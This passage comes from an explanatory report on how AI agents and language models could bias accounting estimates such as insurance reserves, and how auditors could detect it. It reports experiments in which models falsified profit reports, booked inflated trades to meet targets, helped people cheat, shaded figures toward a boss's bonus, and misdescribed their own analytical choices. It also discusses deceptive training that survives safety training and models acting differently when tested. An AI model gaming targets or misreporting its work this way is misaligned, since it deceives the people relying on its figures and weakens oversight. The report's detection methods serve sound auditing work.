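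The researchers compared profitable years with loss-making ones, so the results don't separate the effect of the threat of dismissal from that of the loss itself. A model might also falsify later reports to stay consistent with an earlier false one, which would raise the rate of falsification each year even under constant pressure. The models date from 2025, and current ones may behave better. However, GPT-6 Astra's swaps show that a capable recent model can still respond badly to a target.

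The models could calculate revenue minus expenses, so these false reports were plain fraud. A model under the same threat could lower a reserve without inventing a transaction or overwriting any data. The experiment doesn't show whether models would do this more or less readily than they would falsify a report.

### Books that have to balance

Bookkeepers must also make the ledger agree with the bank statement, a target unrelated to profit. An AI agent can meet it by finding the mistake or by adding an entry that covers the gap, and the totals will look the same either way.

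Penrose Labs' AccountingBench (2025) tested how well models keep a real software company's books over a year. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. By the end, they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before understanding the source data, and they stopped trying to correct mistakes once these had built up. The drift is evidence of compounding errors, not of bias towards a particular profit.

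Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) reports that no model scored above 85% on the company's own accounting benchmark. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* describes a benchmark more directly relevant to misreporting, FinBalance, in which leading models turned documents into journal entries and then reported a balance sheet. The reported balance sheets differed significantly from what the models' own entries added up to.

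These tests use different tasks, so they don't measure progress since AccountingBench. They do show that a balance sheet can look plausible even when the entries behind it don't support it. Frequent unintentional errors would make bias harder to detect, and management could add to the bias by correcting only the mistakes that lower profit.

### What a warning can prevent

Sugiura and colleagues added one sentence telling the two GPT-6 Astra agents in CoffeeBench either that an external auditor would report any trade that was not at a market price, or that booking revenue without economic substance was fraud. With either sentence, none of the three runs contained an inflated swap. The agents sold real coffee below cost instead, so the first roaster's average revenue fell from $34,514 to about $17,300 and it missed its target. The roaster also went from roughly breaking even to losing $2,065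 with the audit warning and $3,896 with the prohibition, which shows that a bad target can damage a business even when the agent is honest.

Other warnings were much less effective. Lu and colleagues found that a simple defensive prompt had a limited effect on false profit reports. In So's experiment, reminding the models that missed risks are costly didn't remove the effect of the profit objective. The warnings in CoffeeBench may have worked because they described the forbidden trade precisely. Similarly, So and Imas found that an instruction to ignore a named bonus worked better than a general reminder.

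A company would find it hard to write an equally precise rule for reserves. A kilogram of coffee sold at 1,700 times its cost is easy to recognise, but 3% growth in repair costs may be an honest assumption. The rule would have to forbid choosing an assumption because of its effect on profit, and the agent's reason may not be visible. It would be simpler to give the profit target only to agents that can't influence the reserve estimate.

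### How training could make the habit last

A company can delete a target from a prompt, but a model that has learned from rewards may keep the learned behaviour afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training process adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more common.

Suppose a company trains an agent by rewarding it when the insurer meets its profit target. At first the agent lowers the reserve in 2% of attempts, which always meets the target, and otherwise tries to improve the business, which meets it one time in five. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it succeeds, the odds of lowering the reserve rise fivefold per round. The share of attempts that lower the reserve goes from 2% to 9%, 34%, 72% and then 93% after four rounds. This can happen even if nobody means to reward misreporting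 and the agent has no wish to deceive anyone.

Auditors could slow this down by rejecting reserves that are too low. But in this example, lowering the reserve would keep becoming more common unless auditors rejected more than 80% of such reserves, because at lower rejection rates it would still succeed more often than honest work. A penalty for each rejection would deter the agent sooner, but it would also reward reserves that are just high enough to pass. For claims that settle slowly, training on annual profit would end long before the hindsight error appeared.

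Real training is more complicated than this calculation, and the profit-goal experiments described above put the goal in the prompt rather than training a model on it. However, related research supports parts of the argument. Li and colleagues cite work in which simple pricing programs learned by trial and error to collude without any explicit agreement. A 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, cited by So, found that deceptive behaviour deliberately trained into models could survive later safety training. If an agent learned to lower reserves and that behaviour also persisted, it might keep lowering them for a principal who had no profit target and wanted an accurate figure.

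### People who set vague goals

The person who chooses an AI system's target may ask it for dishonest results that they wouldn't report themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a die-roll task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten rolls in private and received one cent for each point they reported, so honest reporting earned about 35 cents and always reporting a six earned 60.

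In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways: writing rules for what to report after each roll, choosing a set of examples to train the machine, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | about 75% |
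| Chose training examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they don't have to state the lie explicitly. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never writes "report a six when the die shows a two". Choosing training examples also closely resembles an insurer leaving high settlements out of its data, since in both cases a person selects the data and the machine produces the false figure.

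The 15% honesty rate probably exaggerates how many people meant to cheat. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the most accurate one as honest. Someone who picked a setting at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time, and others may have seen a middle setting as a reasonable compromise. The drop in honesty from 95% to 75% is stronger evidence of intentional cheating, because those participants had to write down each false report.

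In a second study, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, regardless of how they had to give instructions, although the researchers had expected more people to delegate when the method was vaguer. People therefore didn't seem to delegate to a machine in order to get cover, but many used that cover when they had it.

When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people, but the machines complied more often. About half of the human assistants refused to cheat fully, even though they earned more by complying. Köbis and colleagues' published working paper reports 98% compliance from GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 79% from Llama 3.3. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls at the end of the user's message reduced compliance the most. These are old models,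 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's refusals in CoffeeBench suggest that some newer ones are less willing to help.

### Managers with a human or a software assistant

The one experiment here in which people set accounting estimates suggests the opposite. Kipp, Curtis and Li (2020), in *The Attenuating Effect of Intelligent Agents and Agent Autonomy*, recruited 146 people with management experience through the online platform Mechanical Turk. The participants imagined running a division whose results were too weak to earn them a promotion. They could raise or lower each of three estimates, for bad debts, obsolete stock and warranty repairs, by up to $100,000. The case materials suggested that the estimates should go up because business was getting worse.

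Each participant had an assistant, either a senior accountant called Bob or a machine learning program called B.O.B., who would gather evidence to support the chosen figures. Both groups moved the three estimates in the convenient direction. Participants with the human assistant lowered them by a total of about $69,000 on average, compared with about $33,000 for those with the software.

This difference is only weak evidence (p = 0.088). The result for autonomy was similar. Participants lowered the estimates by about $69,000 when the assistant sometimes departed from instructions, and by about $32,000 when it was predictable (p = 0.070). Kipp and colleagues propose that managers feel more in control of software and so find it harder to blame it for the result. Their measurements only partly support this explanation. Participants felt most in control of the predictable software and least in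 control of the unpredictable software, with the human assistants in between, so on average they felt no more in control of software than of a person. Kipp and colleagues detected the proposed chain from autonomy through control and blame to lower estimates only for human assistants.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they compared different things. Köbis and colleagues found their largest effects when they compared people who reported for themselves with people who delegated through a vague instruction. Kipp and colleagues compared a human assistant with a software assistant. When Köbis and colleagues made that comparison, they found no clear difference in what people asked for, which is compatible with a small or uncertain advantage for software.

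The participants in the two studies also delegated different parts of the job. Kipp and colleagues' managers chose and entered the figures themselves, knowing that an auditor might reject a convenient number and report whoever was responsible. They left only the supporting evidence to the assistant. In the die-roll task, nobody could check the private rolls, and the people with the dial never entered a number. One possible explanation for both sets of results is that people misreport more when they feel less responsible for the exact figure, regardless of who is legally responsible for it. Using a machine could make people feel more or less responsible, depending on how they use it.

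Other differences could matter. The stakes in the die-roll task were a few cents, and Kipp and colleagues' participants received $3 whatever they answered. Participants in the 2020 experiment saw a short description of the software with a picture of a desktop computer. Managers might find it easier to blame a language model that discusses the evidence and writes its own memo.

If feeling less responsible explains the pattern, the wording of a request matters for reserves. A finance director who has to type "book $92 million" might hesitate, while one who tells an agent to "estimate the reserve and keep us on plan" has not asked for a particular figure. The agent could then lower the reserve to meet the target, and the director could sincerely say that the agent had chosen the number.

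## What earnings-management tests can see when a model makes the estimate

If a finance director never names a target figure and the agent never mentions one, an outsider has only the published accounts to examine. Researchers developed their tests of such accounts on figures set by people. Ding and colleagues came closest to trying one on a model when they checked whether their reserving models' errors varied with managers' motives, but no insurer had booked those estimates. What the tests would find in a model's figures therefore mostly has to be inferred from how the tests work. The observed evidence consists of one experiment with language models and some studies of real accounts that don't isolate the effect of AI.

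### Steady biases in an accrual regression

*Earnings management* explains that accrual studies usually leave out banks and insurers because the data needed to calculate their accruals aren't available. Suppose instead that a manufacturer has assets and revenue of $1 billion and should hold a warranty reserve of 5% of revenue, or $50 million. Its new model was trained on past reserves that were 4% too low, so the company books $48 million and this year's profit is $2 million too high.

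Next year revenue grows by 10%. The reserve should be $55 million and the model gives $52.8 million, which is $2.2 million short. But the company also has to pay for the $2 million of repairs that the old reserve didn't cover, so its profit is only $0.2 million too high. In general:

effect on accruals = 4% × 5% × change in revenue = 0.002 × change in revenue

The Jones regression includes the change in revenue, so if the researcher fits it to earlier years of the same company with the same bias, the coefficient on revenue rises by 0.002 and none of the bias appears in the residual. If the researcher fits it to unbiased companies instead, the residual is 0.02% of assets. Even the first-year jump is only 0.2% of assets, while the ordinary spread of these residuals is 9.3%.

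Better regressions don't help with this kind of bias. Collins and colleagues let accruals depend non-linearly on growth. Their models produced fewer false alarms and still detected earnings management in companies that later restated their accounts. But the added flexibility also gives the regression more ways to absorb a bias that grows with sales.

Accrual tests also miss manipulation that is much cruder. *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance* set the cut-off for several accrual measures to minimise the total expected cost of mistakes. The measures missed 84% of the cases in which the SEC had taken action over inflated profits, and wrongly flagged 7% of the other companies. If 2% of companies were inflating their profits, only about one flagged company in 22 would be a real case. A score built from simple warning signs, such as unusual changes in stock or in bad-debt reserves, missed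 at most about a quarter of the cases. However, most of the companies in those cases had broken accounting rules, whereas a reserve inside the reasonable range breaks no rule that an outsider can see.

A steady bias is also less useful to management than it looks. An insurer whose reserve is always 4% too low gains $3.8 million of profit in the first year and nothing in the second, unless its business grows. To gain $3.8 million every year, it would have to keep widening the shortfall, which would reach $19 million, or almost 20% of the reserve, after five years. So the biases that accrual tests are worst at finding mainly distort the balance sheet, making the insurer look better able to pay its claims than it is.

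### One choice that lasts for years

Suppose the insurer chooses the model that treats last year's rise in repair costs as a one-off, and keeps using it. The reserve falls from $95.8 million to $91.2 million, which raises profit by $4.6 million in the year of the change. If the business and the shortfall then stay the same size, there is no second jump in profit to detect.

The test that looks for a later reversal has the same problem. Dechow and colleagues made their test more powerful by looking for low accruals after high ones. Here the old shortfall reverses each year, but a new one of equal size hides the reversal until the company replaces the model. The reversal might then not show up until eight years after the choice, under a different finance director.

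Tests of profit persistence also depend on bias that varies from year to year. In the theoretical model of Gerakos and colleagues, a company that adjusts only its accruals has less persistent profits when the adjustments vary more. The slope that links this year's profit to next year's change in profit goes from −0.174 to −0.204 as the standard deviation of the adjustments rises from 1.6% to 2.8% of assets. A constant adjustment has a standard deviation of zero, so it would not change the slope.

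Testing whether reserve revisions are predictable works better. An insurer whose first estimate of each year's claims is too low will revise its estimates upwards year after year, while other insurers won't, so one revision will help predict the next. But Beaver and McNichols found this pattern in figures from long before insurers used such models, and honest estimates that are slow to adjust can also produce it.

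When a statistical model makes an estimate, tests of that single estimate can miss bias in the model but detect management's later adjustments more easily. Suppose a bank's model calculates the loan-loss allowance from nonperforming loans and a few other facts. A researcher who predicts the allowance from the same facts will get a residual close to zero even if the model is biased, because the bias is in the model's coefficients and so becomes part of the prediction. If management then adds an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's figure, it will stand out more clearly than it would have among the many small judgments of a human estimator.

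### Choices remade to reach a target

When companies remake the choice every quarter, the pattern in reported earnings is more familiar. If they search for an acceptable reserve only when profit would otherwise miss the target, fewer companies will report profits just below it, whether a person or an agent does the searching. The shortage of 4s in earnings per share should appear for the same reason.

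There is some evidence that language models leave this trace. In So and Imas's experiment, the company was $30,000 short of the profit that would earn the chief executive a bonus. Spending only $45,000 on the $75,000 research programme would save exactly that amount. When the models reported to the chief executive and the bonus was at stake, 9.7% of their recommendations were between $40,000 and $50,000, compared with 2.2% when the bonus was safe.

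The difference is more striking in the exact amounts. When the bonus was at stake, 30 of 320 recommendations for research were for exactly $45,000, compared with none when the bonus was safe. For the marketing campaign, where $50,000 closed the gap, 16 of 318 recommendations were for that amount when the bonus was at stake, compared with 1 of 320 when it was safe. The models that reported to the auditor also chose $45,000 for research in 13 of 320 cases when the bonus was at stake, so a cluster doesn't prove that a model was serving its boss.

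So and Imas looked at the research band only during the review of their paper and call the result exploratory. The decision was also about spending rather than an accounting estimate, and the documents included the target and the shortfall. Still, nobody asked for $45,000, and so many models would probably not have recommended that amount unless they had worked out what the target required. This is reasonable evidence that a threshold test can work on language models.

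A test for profits clustered just above a target works only if the model stops near the target. In several of the examples that So and Imas print, the model cut the whole programme, which took profit $45,000 past the target, too far to form a cluster. Reserve estimates could overshoot in the same way. If the insurer fits 20 models and books the lowest estimate, that estimate averages $90.4 million, which puts profit $1.6 million above the target. The gap below the target would remain, but the bump just above it would be spread out.

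Finding the gap also requires many companies. In the earlier example of three profit bands with 60, 100 and 140 companies, about 22 of the 100 companies in the middle band would have to move up a band for a test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of finding a gap. With ten times as many companies, about 7% of the middle band would be enough.

To judge whether estimating models caused a shortage of small reported losses, a researcher needs to know whether the shortage existed before companies adopted them. *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared* (Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson, 2015) reports that the shortage vanished in the United States soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened financial reporting, and had not returned. A new shortage among American companies that had adopted models would therefore be informative. In Europe, Chardonnens and Wallmeier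 (2024) found that the shortage persisted after a similar reform, so a researcher there would have to show that it grew among companies after they adopted models, and grew more than among companies that hadn't.

### Twenty-five years of one insurer's reserves

The hindsight error can detect a steady bias that the other tests miss, because it compares the reserve with the cost of the claims. The cost is time. Suppose the insurer always books the lowest of 20 estimates, so that its reserves average 5.6% too low, and that honest errors have a standard deviation of 10% from year to year. For a test at the 5% level that looks for bias in either direction, an 80% chance of detection requires the average error to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero:

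years needed = (2.8 × 10 / 5.6)² = 25

Looking only for reserves that are too low would reduce this to 20 years. Both figures assume that the errors are independent and that the tester knows how large honest errors usually are.

| How the bias arose | Size of the bias | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a second model only when the first reserve is too high | 1.4% | 400 |
| Learning from past reserves that were 4% too low | 4% | 49 |
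| Capping large claims at $20,000 | 4.5% | 39 |
| Booking the lowest of 20 estimates | 5.6% | 25 |
| Training the model to minimise absolute error | 16.5% | 3 |

Four years were enough to detect bias in the earlier example because honest errors there had a standard deviation of only about 3%. That figure covered chance and the difficulty of estimating from 500 settled claims, but not changes that affect all the claims together, such as a jump in court awards. *Back-Testing the ODP Bootstrap & Mack Bootstrap Models* (2019) found that every reserving model it tested appeared to understate the spread of outcomes, so 10% is a safer assumption than 3%, though the right figure differs between lines of insurance.

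The 25 years also don't include the wait for the last claims to settle. *Empirical Evidence for Alternative Loss Development Horizons* suggests that a short wait is enough to find errors across a sample of insurers, but that measuring a single insurer's error accurately takes much longer. Few companies will also use one model for 25 years. If the insurer replaces its model every three years and the new one has a different bias, the tester has to start again each time.

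### When insurers share a model

Pooling is the obvious way to save time. If 25 insurers had the same bias and their honest errors were independent, one year of their reserves would be as informative as 25 years of one insurer's. But insurers face the same inflation and the same courts. If a share ρ of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, the standard error of the average over N insurers is:

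10% × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With 25 insurers and ρ = 0.3, the standard error is 5.7% instead of 2%. The chance of detecting the bias in one year falls from 80% to about 16%, and adding more insurers hardly helps, because the standard error cannot fall below 5.5%. A tester who ignored the common part would find bias in about half of the years that had none.

American insurers' low estimates for accidents in 1997 to 2001 show how serious shared errors can be in real accounts. *The Ignorance of Crowds*, a preliminary draft by Cifci, Liu and colleagues (2022), puts the shortfall in three lines of insurance at more than $30 billion. In the worst year, 1999, the first estimates were 17% short in commercial car insurance, 24% in workers' compensation and 27% in other liability.

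Cifci and colleagues blame a popular reserving method that combines a company's own early payments with a prior expectation of what claims will cost. For individual companies, whose early payments are erratic, the method was more accurate than the main alternative. But the companies had similar expectations, so their errors ran in the same direction and didn't cancel out when their reserves were added up. If every insurer gives 60% weight to a shared expectation that is 20% too low, the industry's total will be 12% too low however many insurers there are.

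A reserving model that many insurers buy from one vendor could have the same effect. Even if it is the best model available to each insurer, it might make their errors more alike, which raises ρ.

The usual remedy, comparing insurers with and without a motive for bias, still works when the insurers share only honest errors. With ρ = 0.3, about 35 insurers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5.6% difference in a single year. But if both groups use the same biased vendor model, subtracting one group from the other removes the bias along with the shared error. The researcher would be right that motives made no difference, but could wrongly conclude that the reserves were unbiased. Comparing the vendor's customers with other insurers would reveal the bias if insurers disclosed which model they used and enough of them used something else.

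Insurers that use the same software can still bias their estimates differently. Allstate, for example, tuned its own copy of Colossus. Where each insurer chooses its own settings, comparing insurers with stronger and weaker motives to manage earnings can still reveal whether managers steered the estimates.

### What a model leaves behind

So far, the models have mostly made management bias harder to detect. But they make it easier to detect for anyone who can see the company's records, because that person can rerun a statistical model but not a manager's reasoning.

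Suppose an auditor runs last year's model and this year's model on this year's claims, and gets $95.8 million from the first and $91.2 million from the second. The whole $4.6 million difference comes from the change of model, because the claims are the same and inflation, court awards and luck affect both figures alike. The auditor therefore doesn't need 25 years to measure the effect of the change, but needs more evidence, such as a run of changes, to explain why the company made it. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt the company's chance of meeting its target, eight helpful ones in a row would occur only 0.4% of the time. This pattern is stronger evidence if the helpful changes sometimes raised the estimate and sometimes lowered it, because a genuine trend in costs wouldn't explain that.

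Version records can also make the reversal test workable, because they show when a company adopted or dropped a model, so the tester at least knows which periods to examine. A company that saves the model's raw output has a record of the exact dollar amount of every overlay.

An auditor can get hindsight errors sooner by rerunning today's model on old data. For each of, say, the past 15 years, the auditor refits the model on the data available at the time and compares its estimates with what the claims cost. This would expose the model that minimises absolute error, and also one that had copied managers' low reserves, if the bias was large enough. But a model that management chose for the wrong reason could still pass. For example, a model that treats a rise in repair costs as a one-off may have been right about as often as wrong in the past, and so have no average bias, yet the company may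 have picked it only because it gives a low figure this year. To detect that, the auditor needs the estimates that the company rejected.

Some language models can't be rerun in this way. So and Imas, who sent their requests through an online routing service, warn that a recorded model name doesn't guarantee that the same underlying model will answer again. Nobody can therefore count on reproducing an old answer exactly. A company can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but with a hosted one it has to save the prompts, documents and answers when it makes the estimate.

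Models can also give outsiders a benchmark. As Bertomeu proposed, a researcher can build a reserving model from public filings and compare its estimate with the booked figure. Surprises that affect both estimates cancel out. If the difference between them, absent bias, had a standard deviation of 5% instead of 10%, detecting a 5.6% bias would take about six years instead of 25, and the researcher would not have to wait for claims to settle. But close agreement would be weak evidence that the booked figure is unbiased if the benchmark was trained on the same reserves as the company's model.

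The written explanation may become less useful as evidence if a language model drafts it, because the wording may reflect the model's usual phrasing more than the managers' motives. Jaspersen and colleagues' classifier, which relied on managers revealing their motives through their choice of words, already had little success.

### Which routes become harder to detect

These verdicts are derived from the tests' workings and compare each route with the same bias in a figure that managers set by hand.

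| Route | Using published accounts | Using the company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from managers' past estimates | Harder, because the bias is steady | Easier, by comparing the model with final costs |
| Unsuitable training target or capped claims | Harder, unless the bias is large | Easier, if the company kept the original claims |
| Model or assumption chosen once | Harder after the first year | Easier, if the company kept the rejected estimates |
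| Choice remade to reach a target | Little change, since gaps and reversals remain | Easier, because each change has a measurable effect |
| Overlay | Easier, if the company discloses it | Easier, because the amount is on record |
| Agent told to reach a profit target | Little change, if it stops near the target | Easier, if the company kept the instruction |
| Language model leaning towards its principal's number | Harder, if the shift is small and steady | Still hard, because there may be no rejected estimate |
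| Biased model shared by many insurers | Harder, because comparisons cancel the bias | Easier, for someone who can test the vendor's model |

Slight bias in a language model's estimates is the hardest case to detect. An estimate of $94.5 million is about 1.3% too low, so the hindsight test would need more than 400 years to reveal the bias. It is also above the $92 million target, so estimates like it need not cluster there. The log may contain one request and one sensible answer, with no discarded models and no instruction to meet a target. An auditor could learn more by changing the information the model has about its principal's wishes and checking whether the estimate moves.

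## Testing the model for a preferred number

An auditor can ask a language model to estimate the same reserve 150 times and tell it in only half of the runs that a bonus is at stake. Each run can start afresh from a file that the auditor controls, whereas a manager would remember earlier attempts and what they had been told about the bonus. The auditor can also rerun an agent's search for a specification, read the reasoning it wrote and, with enough access, look for preferences inside the model.

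### Changing only the distance to the target

So and Imas suggest screening models with a version of their own experiment, in which the tester keeps the task fixed, changes whether the principal has an interest in the answer, and measures how much the recommendation changes. An auditor could do this in four steps for the insurer with 10,000 open claims.

1. Prepare two copies of the file with the same claims and instructions. In one, an unbiased reserve would leave profit $3.8 million below the level that earns the chief executive a bonus. In the other, profit is safely above that level.
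2. Run the model many times on each copy, in separate sessions, and compare the average reserves.
3. Prepare a placebo pair in which the bonus depends on a customer satisfaction score, which the reserve can't affect. The score is just too low in one copy and high enough in the other.
4. Subtract any shift in the placebo pair from the shift in the profit pair.

The file should attribute the profit shortfall to something unrelated to claims, such as lower investment income, because even an unbiased model might otherwise treat a bad year as evidence about what the claims will cost. The placebo is needed because models can react to details unrelated to the target. In Wang's audit experiment, adding one irrelevant sentence about a team meeting halved the rate at which Qwen followed the partner.

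The number of runs depends on how much the estimates vary. Suppose their standard deviation is $2.9 million and the auditor wants to detect a shift of $1.3 million, from $95.8 million to $94.5 million. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level:

runs per copy = 2 × (2.8 × 2.9 / 1.3)² ≈ 78

The hindsight test would need more than 400 years to find the same bias. Subtracting the placebo shift adds noise, so the full test needs about 156 runs on each of the four copies, or 624 in total. These would cost about $1,050 at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid for their agents. About ten runs per copy would be enough to detect a shift of $3.8 million without the placebo.

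So and Imas needed far more trials. With about 640 in each group, they still couldn't tell whether the models served the chief executive more than the auditor. Their confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 31% of the budget. They would have needed roughly 2,100 trials per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap the size of the one they measured, 3.8 percentage points. Their models tended to recommend either nearly all of the spending or nearly none of it, so the answers varied much more than reserve estimates that differ by a few percent.

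An auditor who finds a shift can look for its cause. If the reserve moves only when the model's own boss gets the bonus, loyalty is the likely explanation. If it moves as much when someone else gets the bonus, the model is probably responding to the target itself. If a mention of $92 million in an unrelated document has the same effect, anchoring would explain it.

### What a swap can miss

The result may depend on the wording of the prompt. So and Imas tried four versions of the instruction to be objective, and the gap between reporting to the chief executive and reporting to the auditor ranged from 3.4 to 11.3 points. The estimates of the gap were too imprecise to show that the wording caused this variation. Reversing the order of the documents made almost no difference. An auditor should still use several wordings, because a result from a single prompt could be a fluke.

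A model might also recognise the test and behave better than it does at work. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents part of a dataset with a description of the whole, the agents noticed the mismatch and spent time trying to explain it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the famous minimum-wage study behind one dataset in 18.7% of its logs. When the researchers changed names, dates and scales to disguise the data, the model still showed no sign of favouring significant results, so recognising the data probably didn't explain its good behaviour in that case. Similarly, in So and Imas's experiment, adding a sentence about external review didn't reduce the models' bias. A more capable model might still treat an audit differently, so the auditor should use the insurer's real files and change as little as possible.

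More fundamentally, the test can't detect a bias that affects both copies of the file equally, because it measures only the difference between their estimates. A model that learned from past reserves that were 4% too low will give low estimates for both copies. So will a model that assumes every finance department wants a low reserve, whatever the file contains. Even a clear shift shows only that the model tends to favour the target, not how much of the company's booked reserve came from that tendency, especially if people chose among several runs.

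### Where $92 million falls among other defensible estimates

If an agent has searched through many specifications, the auditor needs to know how unusual its chosen figure is. The m-value of Miao and colleagues measures this. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the reported one if there were no real effect, with the analysis fixed and the data varying. An m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis:

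m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result as low or lower, share with a result as high or higher)

An m-value of 0.05 means that 2.5% of the analyses gave a result at least as extreme in the same direction. If someone picked an analysis at random from the same set, its m-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Miao and colleagues build the set with a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. An AI model writes personas with opposing beliefs and a neutral one, several agents analyse the data under each persona, and the researchers keep every specification the agents fit, including those the agents would have discarded. A separate AI reviewer then removes analyses with major errors. For the question of how immigration affects support for the welfare state, 60 agents produced about 6,000 specifications at a cost of about $100, and 4,392 remained after the review.

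Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses that 42 human teams had reported on the same question. If the teams had chosen at random from the agents' set, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among the humans' statistically significant results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

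The excess has other possible explanations. About 20% of the human analyses used a family of methods that the agents never tried, and an unfamiliar method can give an unusual result without selection. The AI reviewer removed flawed analyses from the agents' set, but Miao and colleagues describe no such screening of the human ones. The 897 analyses also came from only 42 teams, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for many of the extreme results. The choice of AI model mattered less. When the researchers rebuilt the set with Codex, the new set agreed with the original on 93% of the classifications at the 0.05 level.

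The m-value would often be too weak a test for a single reserve. If the defensible estimates scatter around $95.8 million with a standard deviation of 3%, about 9% of them are $92 million or lower. The m-value is therefore about 0.19, which wouldn't raise suspicion. Only a reserve below about $90.2 million would have an m-value under 0.05. Management could search until an estimate met its profit target and still book a figure that the test wouldn't flag.

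The test's result also depends on which analyses are in the set. Suppose half of them came from agents that treated last year's rise in repair costs as a one-off, so that their estimates centred on $91.2 million. The m-value of $92 million would rise from 0.19 to about 0.70, although neither the claims nor the reserve had changed. Gunsilius and colleagues make the same objection, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the agents, personas and prompts. An insurer could at least have someone outside management choose these before anyone knows the booked figure.

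Newer models may make the set harder to build. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the persona experiment and got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original model. A significant effect in the expected direction was found by 13 of 18 agents with an anti-immigration persona and 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration persona. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, no agents found one. The newer models seem harder to steer with stated beliefs, which is good. But if personas no longer lead agents to different analyses, the set may leave out methods that sensible people would use, and an honest human choice could look extreme.

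### Replaying the agent on part of the data

Gunsilius and colleagues test directly whether an agent chooses an analysis because of its result. They first let the agent analyse the full dataset and report one finding. Then they run the agent's final code on smaller random samples of the data and identify the samples where the result is at least as significant as it was originally. Fresh copies of the agent, given the original prompt, analyse some of these favourable samples and some of the others from scratch. If the result does not influence the agent's choice, the copies should choose the original analysis about equally often in both groups.

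Their replay of the minimum-wage study shows how the correction works. GPT-6 Luna had data on 410 fast-food restaurants and a request for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. It reported that a higher minimum wage had increased employment, with a p-value of 0.025. In the replays, it chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable samples and 7.2% of the others. Under the assumption of no real effect, favourable samples should occur 2.5% of the time, so the overall chance of choosing this analysis is:

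0.025 × 12.6% + 0.975 × 7.2% ≈ 7.3%

The agent was therefore 12.6 / 7.3 ≈ 1.72 times as likely to choose the analysis when it looked good. Multiplying the original p-value by this ratio gives a corrected p-value of about 0.043. This is still just below 0.05, but its upper confidence limit is 0.052.

In simulations where every true effect was zero, the correction reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three published studies, with the treatment shuffled or invented so that it had no effect, the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%. The correction also misses some real effects. It detected a moderate effect in 49.5% of datasets, compared with 78.8% for a test that researchers had fixed in advance. In 19 of the 99 simulated datasets without an effect, none of the replays chose the original analysis, so the correction could not be estimated.

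On the immigration data, the replays revealed Luna's preference for a significant result, but the m-value of that result was 0.23 and did not detect the selection. The agent had picked the clearest of several similar estimates, and its result was ordinary compared with what other agents tried.

An auditor could use the same replay on a reserve, although a reserve has no p-value to correct. Suppose the agent has to decide whether to use three years of claims or five. Three years will give the lower reserve in some random samples of the claim files, and five will in others. An agent that chooses whichever gives the lower reserve is probably choosing the period for its result. Gunsilius and colleagues did something similar with the restaurant data by rerunning each agent's analysis with alternative measures of employment. Agents chose every measure at least twice as often when it gave the most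 significant result, and they chose one measure 12.6 times as often. Nobody in these experiments tried this with reserves.

Claim files would also fit the method's assumptions poorly. The correction requires independent units, such as separate people or whole countries, and excludes time series. Claims are affected by the same courts and inflation, so a random sample of them can't simulate a different economic history. The method also requires the agent to describe its analysis truthfully, although a second model can check the descriptions. The most serious limitation for accounts is the assumption that nobody changes the prompt after seeing a result. A finance director who dislikes $95.8 million and asks for another version violates that assumption, and replaying only the last request would not reveal this.

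### Reading the model's reasoning

A reasoning trace can show a motive directly, as in the trial where So and Imas's model calculated that ending the research programme would secure the bonus. Reading a trace also takes far fewer resources than rerunning the model a few hundred times. But people or other models have to interpret it, and they may disagree about what it shows.

So and Imas had three AI judges label a sample of the texts. The judges' agreement was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, on whether the model's explanation to its boss treated the bonus target as a goal. It was only 0.09 on the same question about reasoning traces, and 0.02 on whether a trace acknowledged a conflict of interest. A trace often mentions the bonus, dismisses it and returns to it, so it may be hard to tell whether the model ever adopted it as a goal. Counting the traces that mention a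 target is easier, but the count can include honest models that mention the target only to set it aside.

Agents' comments on their own restraint are just as hard to interpret. In the immigration analysis, Luna described its further regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". In the minimum-wage analysis, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that it had deliberately not led with its most significant result. The replays supported Claude's account and contradicted Luna's. An auditor with only the two logs would have had little reason to believe one account over the other.

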